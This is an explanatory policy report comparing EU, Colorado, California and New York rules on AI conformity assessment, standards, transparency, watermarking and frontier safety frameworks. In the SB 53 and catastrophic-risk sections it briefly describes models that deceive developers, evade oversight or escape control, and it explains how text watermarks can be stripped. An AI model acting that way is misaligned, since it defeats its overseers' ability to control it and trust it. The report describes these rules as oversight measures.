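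The original AI Act required assessors to examine the AI system's technical documentation but did not require an audit of the quality management system unless the product law did. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus added the audit but deleted the rules on documentation and tests, so under some product laws an assessor could have approved the company's procedures without examining the AI system at all. Under the final text, the assessor must examine the quality management system, check the documentation with the same powers as under Annex VII, and return for audits.

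Notified bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts can also assess the AI in them, if the authority that approved the bodies has checked certain points of their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules for these products start. If a product also appears in Annex III, its provider follows the product law's procedure.

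Several product laws allow a company to assess its own product, without a notified body, if it has applied harmonised standards. The AI Act preserves this option only if the company has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. No company can meet that condition until the missing standards are available.

A more serious gap concerns products that never count as high-risk because the product law covering them requires no third-party assessment. Most custom-made medical devices are in this group, even when a fault could kill the patient. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, which can avoid all of the Act's high-risk requirements, including third-party assessment and the duties on data, testing and oversight. They call for urgent correction, and they seem right, because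 the exemption doesn't depend on how dangerous the software is.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The provider of the ranking tool has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and how to prove that the tool achieves it. If the provider devises its own method, it must be ready to defend that method to an authority. If it follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider must still comply, but an authority that doubts the tool has to explain why following the standard was not enough.

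Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission first sends a request that names the legal provisions to cover. Delegates from national standards bodies then draft the text, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex links each requirement to an article of the Act, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the links. National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. The standard gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it.

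This process has taken much longer than planned. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission sent its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. A revised request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August, and the committee missed that too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee then decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts straight after a successful vote at the consultation stage, to save time. The committee's target was the last quarter of 2026.

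Part of the delay comes from the difficulty of testing AI consistently. A standard needs a test that gives much the same result in different laboratories. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the same AI model can give different outputs for the same input, and that a small change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Two laboratories might feed the ranking tool the same hundred CVs and get different lists. The standard would have to specify how much variation is acceptable and how to measure it. Bias is even harder to test for, because it depends on where and how people use the system.

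EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, avoids most of these problems because it deals with the company's procedures, setting out a quality management system for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, which is probably why European Parliament Research gives October as the month of publication.

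The others were further behind. The table shows the subjects that Nannini and colleagues list and the progress that Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July. All the drafts were still in development on 21 October.

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (Article 17) | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Consultation until 30 July |
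| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | Consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Consultation expected in September |

The standard on bias matters most for the ranking tool, but it is among the last to arrive. A provider can follow EN 18286 in full and still have to prove by its own methods that the tool treats women fairly.

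Even the effect of EN 18286 is not quite certain. In its revised request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. Before the standard was published, Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* only that it would "hopefully" confer the presumption for that article. The Omnibus refers to a presumption that also covers the section of the Act containing Article 17, which supports his hope. This uncertainty is unlikely to cause problems for a provider that relies on the standard, but a court could have to resolve it.

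### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. A provider might reasonably show the certificate to an employer as evidence of good practice, but it does not prove conformity with the AI Act. The Commission has not cited the standard. Smith reports that in May 2024 the AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act. It therefore stayed outside the EU's set of harmonised standards.

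ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with objectives that it largely sets itself, whether it builds AI systems or only uses them. Article 17 of the Act requires a provider to have specific procedures, including one for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also provides little evidence about any one product. A well-run company can sell a bad ranking tool, and the Act requires evidence about the tool itself. Much of the paperwork will overlap, so a certified company has less left to do to comply with the Act, but it should not tell customers that certification alone means it complies.

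### Whether standards bodies decide questions of rights

A standard on bias has to specify what to measure, and the choice can affect who gets a job. A hiring tool might shortlist equal shares of men and women but still reject qualified women more often than qualified men. It would then pass a test of shortlisting rates but fail a test of wrongful rejections. Critics object that choosing the measure is a question of equality law, which elected legislators should answer. Under the AI Act, technical experts in JTC 21 may answer much of it. Companies can more easily pay staff to attend years of committee meetings than an association of disabled workers can.

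Defenders of the system reply that the law sets the goals and the standards only supply the means of meeting them. Bisconti and Galisai argue that the committee's power also has a practical limit. A general AI standard, in their view, cannot set thresholds that suit every sector, because an error rate that people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want separate standards to set the thresholds for each sector. If they are right, the general standard on bias will probably not specify how large a gap between men and women is too large. Until a hiring standard does, each provider will decide for itself, which is hardly more democratic than leaving the decision to the committee. A common method of measurement would at least let an authority compare providers' results.

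Outsiders also have some influence. The European consumer body ANEC has contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short, and Article 41 allows it to adopt common specifications instead if harmonised standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. That would move the decision to a public institution, though still not to a parliament.

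Courts provide another check. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building material, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. In 2024 it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing four such standards, which the Commission had refused to release. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so a rejected job applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination, and the judge would apply equality law regardless of what the standard requires.

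This reply works well for matters such as log formats, where the Act states a clear purpose and engineers know best how to achieve it. It works less well for bias. A court can strike down a standard that fails to serve the law's purpose, but the Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", so a judge has very little to judge the standard by.

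## The case for telling people and letting them contest decisions

Certifying a credit-scoring model requires someone to decide in advance how accurate and fair it must be, and the EU has found that hard. A lighter approach is to make companies tell people when they use AI on them and let those people challenge the result. Writing notices and answering complaints should cost less than documenting and testing a whole system.

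People also know things about themselves that no assessor can discover by testing software. Suppose a lender's model works well, but the lender's records confuse an applicant with someone of the same name and list that person's debt as hers. A conformity assessment would probably miss the error because the model isn't at fault. The applicant could spot it in minutes if the lender told her what data it had used.

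Supporters also see notice as valuable in itself. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen says that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. Article 50 of the AI Act puts this idea into law for conversations with AI and for content it makes or alters. Colorado's new law applies it to decisions about loans, jobs and other important matters, and adds a right to contest them.

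### What Article 50 requires

The table summarises the four duties as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains them. Each also has an exception for certain lawful uses in fighting crime.

| AI system or content | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that interact directly with people | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
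| Systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing and minor changes |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to the system | None beyond crime |
| Deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text under human review and editorial responsibility; lighter rules for art and satire |

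These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Unlike the high-risk rules, Article 50 gives older systems no lasting exemption. The maximum fines are the same as for breaches of the high-risk rules.

A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI by the first interaction at the latest. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague label such as "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions or financial advice. No notice is needed where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission accepts this only where almost no doubt remains. A code-review tool for professional developers meets that test, but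 a customer helpdesk chatbot does not. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as making bookings, must also disclose whom it is acting for.

Article 50's duty on biometric systems is simpler. A museum that photographs visitors to sort them by age group can comply by posting a visible notice at every entrance. The article does not require the museum to explain why it sorts visitors, although data protection law may. A visitor who objects can only stay outside or rely on other laws.

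The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than everyday usage does. The definition covers realistic images, audio or video of people, objects, places or events that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission includes things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can count, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. An advertiser that uses AI to make a product look better than it is must label the image. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal, non-professional reasons is not a deployer and does not have to label it.

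A newspaper doesn't have to tell readers that AI wrote an article if an editor reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers may find this sensible, since they can hold the newspaper to account for errors, but it falls short of the right that Virkkunen describes.

Article 50 also does not cover most software that makes or supports decisions in the background. A job applicant does not converse with the tool that ranks her CV, so the tool does not interact with her in the legal sense. The employer's separate duty to tell her about the tool starts only in December 2027.

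### How marking works and where it fails

A provider can use an image file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture, to record that AI made the image. A digital signature lets others check where the record came from and whether anyone has altered it. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, identifies C2PA as the only technology that meets the EU code's description of such metadata. But people can easily remove metadata, even by accident, for example by taking a screenshot, which copies the picture without the record.

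A watermark is a pattern that people cannot perceive. Because it is in the content itself, it can survive some copying and editing. In text, it usually consists of slight changes to the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several tokens would often work equally well. In one common method, the software uses a secret key to label half the possible tokens as "favoured" at each step and makes the model choose those a little more often. A detector with the key then counts the favoured tokens.

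A detector has much less evidence in a short text than in a long one. Ordinary writing would reach a 60% share of favoured tokens by chance about three times in a thousand in a passage of 200 tokens, but about one time in ten in a passage of 50. A thorough rewrite can remove the evidence even from a long text. Translation can also remove it, and the Commission lists AI translation among the minor changes that need no marking.

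According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. The company says the watermark adds no hidden characters and cannot be traced to a person or a chat. Critics objected that interfering with word choice must worsen the writing. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, about 150 words.

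That code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary. Six independent experts drafted it with contributions from more than 180 stakeholders. It asks providers that sign it to do the following:

- put a watermark in all content, with looser reliability rules for texts under 200 tokens, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz explains;
- add signed metadata wherever the file format supports them;
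- keep existing marks when a user feeds marked content into the system, as far as technically feasible;
- forbid users, in the terms of service, to strip metadata on purpose;
- offer the public a free detector, or a public specification from which others can build one;
- make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

Providers can also keep logs or digital fingerprints of their output to compare with suspect files, but the code doesn't require this. Organisations that publish deepfakes or AI-written text can sign a separate part of the code, which calls for clear labels. The EU has designed a set of icons for this.

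The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Supervisors will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. Other companies must show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission suggests comparing these with the code's. This gives companies a reason to sign. Meta signed but warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

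The law requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. IPTC states that no current technique meets all four criteria. A fact-checker who wants to know where a picture came from has had to upload it to one company's detector after another. The February deadline is meant to solve this problem.

Even a perfect mark helps only if someone looks for it. The Commission encourages social media platforms to preserve marks, but Article 50 does not require this of platforms that only distribute other people's content. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, argued that the code's second draft needed stronger rules on open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and may be able to switch off the software that adds the watermark. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person made the content. Marking will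 still help honest publishers prove what they did, although a determined fraudster can avoid it.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado began with a much more demanding law. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, SB 24-205. The statute required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run risk management programmes and assess their systems' impact. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill despite reservations about its "complex compliance regime" and soon formed a working group to propose changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

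Colorado legislators tried to rewrite the law in the regular session of 2025 but failed. In a special session later that year, they only delayed it, from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 x.AI challenged the law in federal court, claiming that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department then moved to intervene, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC describes the law as a prime target in the Trump administration's campaign to override state AI laws.

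The attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined x.AI in asking the court to delay enforcement. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the resulting order to 27 April. It bars Weiser from acting on any violation that occurs before the court rules on x.AI's request for a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days afterwards. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, so the lawsuit could affect the new law. EPIC notes that the replacement removes many of the disputed provisions, so some or all of x.AI's claims may no longer matter.

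Both houses passed that replacement, SB 26-189, by overwhelming majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both laws. He called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He considers AI a great tool and never wanted to hurt it. To find a balance, he brought more interested parties into the talks. His co-sponsor James Coleman, the Senate president, had a personal reason to want some protection. He once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing. Two weeks later he applied again as James and got the job. Coleman wants to keep technology from discriminating in the same way.

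### A rejected loan applicant under the new law

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a loan, and the bank uses software to score her application. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" a lending decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The bank's software would qualify if its score helped the bank decide whom to reject, even if a loan officer signed the rejection letter.

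Before using the score, the bank must give her clear notice that it uses such software and tell her how to learn more. A prominent link near the application form is enough, so she may well skip it.

If the bank rejects her, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain her rights and how to request further details, including the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has given the bank this information. The bank can withhold trade secrets but must tell her it is doing so. The same duties apply if the bank offers her much worse terms than similar customers receive and those terms would effectively shut her out.

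The Colorado law does not expressly require the bank to state its main reasons for rejecting her, but federal credit law already entitles rejected borrowers to specific reasons. A bank can combine the federal and state notices in one letter if the letter meets both sets of requirements.

She now sees that the bank counted a debt that is not hers. She can ask it to correct the error, because the right to correction covers false or materially inaccurate personal data. The right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so it will not help her if all the data are right and she thinks the score is unfair.

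Her remaining option is to ask for human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision. They must also look at the primary evidence, such as her bank statements, and not simply defer to the software. But the bank owes her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define. A bank might argue that reviewing small loans costs more than the loans are worth. The attorney general must issue rules on these rights by 1 January 2027, and they could settle the point.

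### What Colorado dropped

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required when a company discovers discrimination | Not required, but companies must keep records for three years |
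| Information from developer to deployer | Required | Required, including known limits and notice of important updates |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required; a public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons and the system's contribution | The decision and the system's role |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Required |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
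| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

Colorado kept most of the individual rights but dropped the duties that made companies look for discrimination themselves. Dropping those duties hardly matters for a mistaken debt, but it matters a great deal for the kind of discrimination that Coleman experienced. A rejected borrower normally sees only her own case, and Coleman could tell that something was wrong only because he applied twice under different names. An impact assessment would at least have required the bank to consider whether its software discriminated.

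EPIC regrets the loss of these duties and objects that the new law exempts many industries likely to use automated decisions. Most of its rules do not apply to hospitals and health insurers covered by federal health privacy law, except when they make decisions about employment. Other insurers count as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes such accommodations as missing or underdeveloped in the 2024 statute. Exempting these other insurers makes some sense because the separate law prohibits unfair discrimination. Exempting hospitals from explaining most automated decisions about care is harder to justify. Their patients get only a general notice that the hospital uses advanced technologies, with fuller disclosure if software helps decide who qualifies for financial assistance.

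EPIC also objects that people cannot sue companies that violate their new rights, though the 2024 law did not let them do so either. A borrower who suspects discrimination can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and the new statute helps her somewhat by clarifying that both the bank and the software's developer can be liable. Courts must divide the fault between them, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. But if the bank merely ignores her request for human review, she can only complain to the attorney general.

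His office will have few people to deal with such complaints. For the budget year that ends in June 2027, the legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but it covers lenders, landlords, employers and schools across the state.

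## The case for making frontier developers publish their safety practices

Rights to an explanation and an appeal help people who know that software was used to make a decision about them, but they would not help the victims of a biological weapon that someone built using a chatbot. Such an attack could kill thousands of people who had never used the chatbot, and a human reviewer could not reverse the harm.

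Supporters of a different kind of law argue that only a few models are capable enough to contribute to harm on this scale, so legislators can leave almost every company alone. They also accept that nobody yet knows which technical rules would make those models safe. A test written into a statute could be out of date within a year. They therefore want the law to require developers of the most capable models to publish a document describing how they manage the gravest risks, follow it and report serious failures. This document, usually called a safety framework, typically covers which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

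Some companies had already begun to publish frameworks voluntarily. Leading developers promised to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that had kept the promise and six that had not, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describe published frameworks as an industry best practice but add that not every developer reports enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

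Anthropic endorsed the California bill, and its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. A developer's approval is some evidence that the law is workable, but it also suggests that the law requires little that Anthropic was not already doing.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

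The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Much of the documentation is for companies that build on the model. For example, a start-up that makes a hiring tool from someone else's language model needs to know what the model can and cannot do.

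Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Training compute is only a rough proxy for capability, so the Commission can also designate models below this threshold.

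The Act states these duties in a few lines. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it over about a year, with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission. It has three chapters:

- Transparency, which includes a standard form for documenting a model;
- Copyright, which helps providers write the policy that the Act requires;
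- Safety and Security, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the third chapter agrees to write a safety framework with measurable criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It must set these criteria in advance, test each new model against them and release the model only if the risk is low enough. It must also report the results to the AI Office and use outside evaluators, unless it cannot find anyone qualified or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

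The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU's version of this approach therefore relies mainly on disclosure to a regulator.

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, though Meta signed the later code on marking AI-generated content.

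### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Article 55(2), which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, lets providers of models with systemic risk "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. It gives a presumption of conformity to providers that follow the standard, but not to those that follow the Code.

A signatory of the Code can offer its adherence only as evidence of compliance, and the Commission may find that evidence insufficient. This makes some sense, because the Code did not go through the vote by national standards bodies and the formal citation that a harmonised standard requires.

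In practice the gap may be small. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed it in full. The Commission also promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that haven't signed must persuade the Commission that their own methods are good enough.

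During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can demand documents, then require access to the model to evaluate it, and finally request measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, an intentional or negligent breach can cost a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 also allows fines for withholding documents or refusing access to the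 model.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

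Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The legislature based SB 53 on their advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

His earlier objection applies to the new law too. SB 53 covers frontier developers, which train models using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A small firm with a dangerous model would be exempt from most or all of the law. The legislature partly addressed this by having the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to these definitions every year.

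It is also hard to tell whom SB 53 covers. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws, the Washington think tank CSIS concludes that the law would reach only two developers, OpenAI and xAI. CSIS relies on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked only three models above 10^26 operations, all from those two developers, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The count of two developers is probably too low, because Anthropic has also published a framework to comply with the law.

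The law lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must cover, but lets the developer decide how to handle each one. For a risk such as a model helping a novice make a nerve agent, the developer must describe how it decides what level of ability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies at that level and how it reviews them before release. It must also explain how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it deals with risks from its own use of the model, including the risk that the model evades oversight.

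Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders took part. They can black out trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify what they remove.

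Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, injury, or harm that the law calls catastrophic. By the time a developer had to report a theft, it could be too late to prevent the damage. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause harm.

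Developers must report one category of incident even if it causes no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public will see only a yearly summary of these reports, without names, starting in January 2027.

SB 53 also relies on insiders to report problems. Frontier developers may not punish employees working on critical safety risks who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Only California's general whistleblower law protects employees in other roles.

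The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer for missing documents, unreported incidents, materially false or misleading statements, or failure to follow its own framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and New York soon followed it. The New York legislature had passed the stricter RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

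Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with an almost verbatim copy of SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators then negotiated some additions. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that rewrote it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares California's law with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

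| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows of the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
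| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection | No special protection |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

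The new office may be New York's most important addition. Large developers must register with it and share its running costs, so it should be better staffed for its work than Colorado's attorney general is for his. It can write rules that require developers to report or publish more. CSIS regrets that the amended act dropped whistleblower protection, which imposes little burden and can give early warning. The omission is odd because the law depends heavily on what developers say about themselves. Illinois has since followed California's pattern and added a mandatory audit.

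### Catastrophic and systemic risk

California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words. The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk", in Article 3(65), is much broader.

| | Catastrophic risk (California and New York) | Systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Significant impact on the EU market; no figure |
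| Kinds of harm | Death, injury and damage to property | Harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| How it arises | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control | Any risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that can spread at scale through products built on the model |
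| Exclusions | Information already public in similar form; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | None in the definition |

A model that manipulated millions of voters could pose a systemic risk under the EU definition, and the Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The same model would fall outside the American definition unless people died or property was damaged. A model that defrauded thousands of people separately might also fall outside it, because the law counts only losses from a single incident. The EU definition covers both cases, but developers have to guess what impact is "significant".

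The two approaches also have different reporting deadlines. The EU Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### How good the published frameworks are

Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a French research organisation, scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A score of 0% meant that a framework did not mention a subject, and 100% meant that it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

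Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and hardly any described a way to discover new kinds of risk. Most had no senior executive responsible for risk. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42, the third-placed company, write its framework.

These scores are not evidence that anyone broke the law. The researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, rather than from SB 53 or the Code. They also assessed documents written before California's law took effect. A more informative figure is the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion, because it means most developers could do much better without inventing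 new practices.

A comparison with the Code was more favorable. CSIS reports that in 2025 researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' frameworks with the Code's safety and security measures and found a great deal of alignment. The two results are compatible if the frameworks cover the right subjects but commit the companies to little.

In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on material gathered up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, so the reasons for the grades deserve more attention than the exact grades. The panel found that even the better frameworks sometimes lacked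 numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

Mistral's grade also shows that the public may learn little about developers' safety practices under the EU's rules. Mistral has signed the Code, but the institute still had to urge it to publish a full framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company has a good framework that it keeps private or has none.

Nobody has shown that safety frameworks make models safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their effectiveness uncertain, partly because most are recent and there are no standardised outside audits.

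### Whether developers can set their own bar

The obvious objection to these laws is that they let each developer decide for itself what is too dangerous. A developer could publish a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it and still comply with SB 53.

Supporters reply that publication makes broken promises punishable. In 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document on a model's tests and limits, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. At the time it faced little more than criticism. A large frontier developer that did the same now would violate its own framework and probably also the duty to publish a transparency report, and California could seek a penalty for each violation.

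This reply works for promises as clear as that one, but many are vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. The researchers consider it legally unclear what would violate a framework. An attorney general would struggle to prove a violation if a company had only said it might consider doing something. A penalty for breaking promises also gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove firm promises from its framework.

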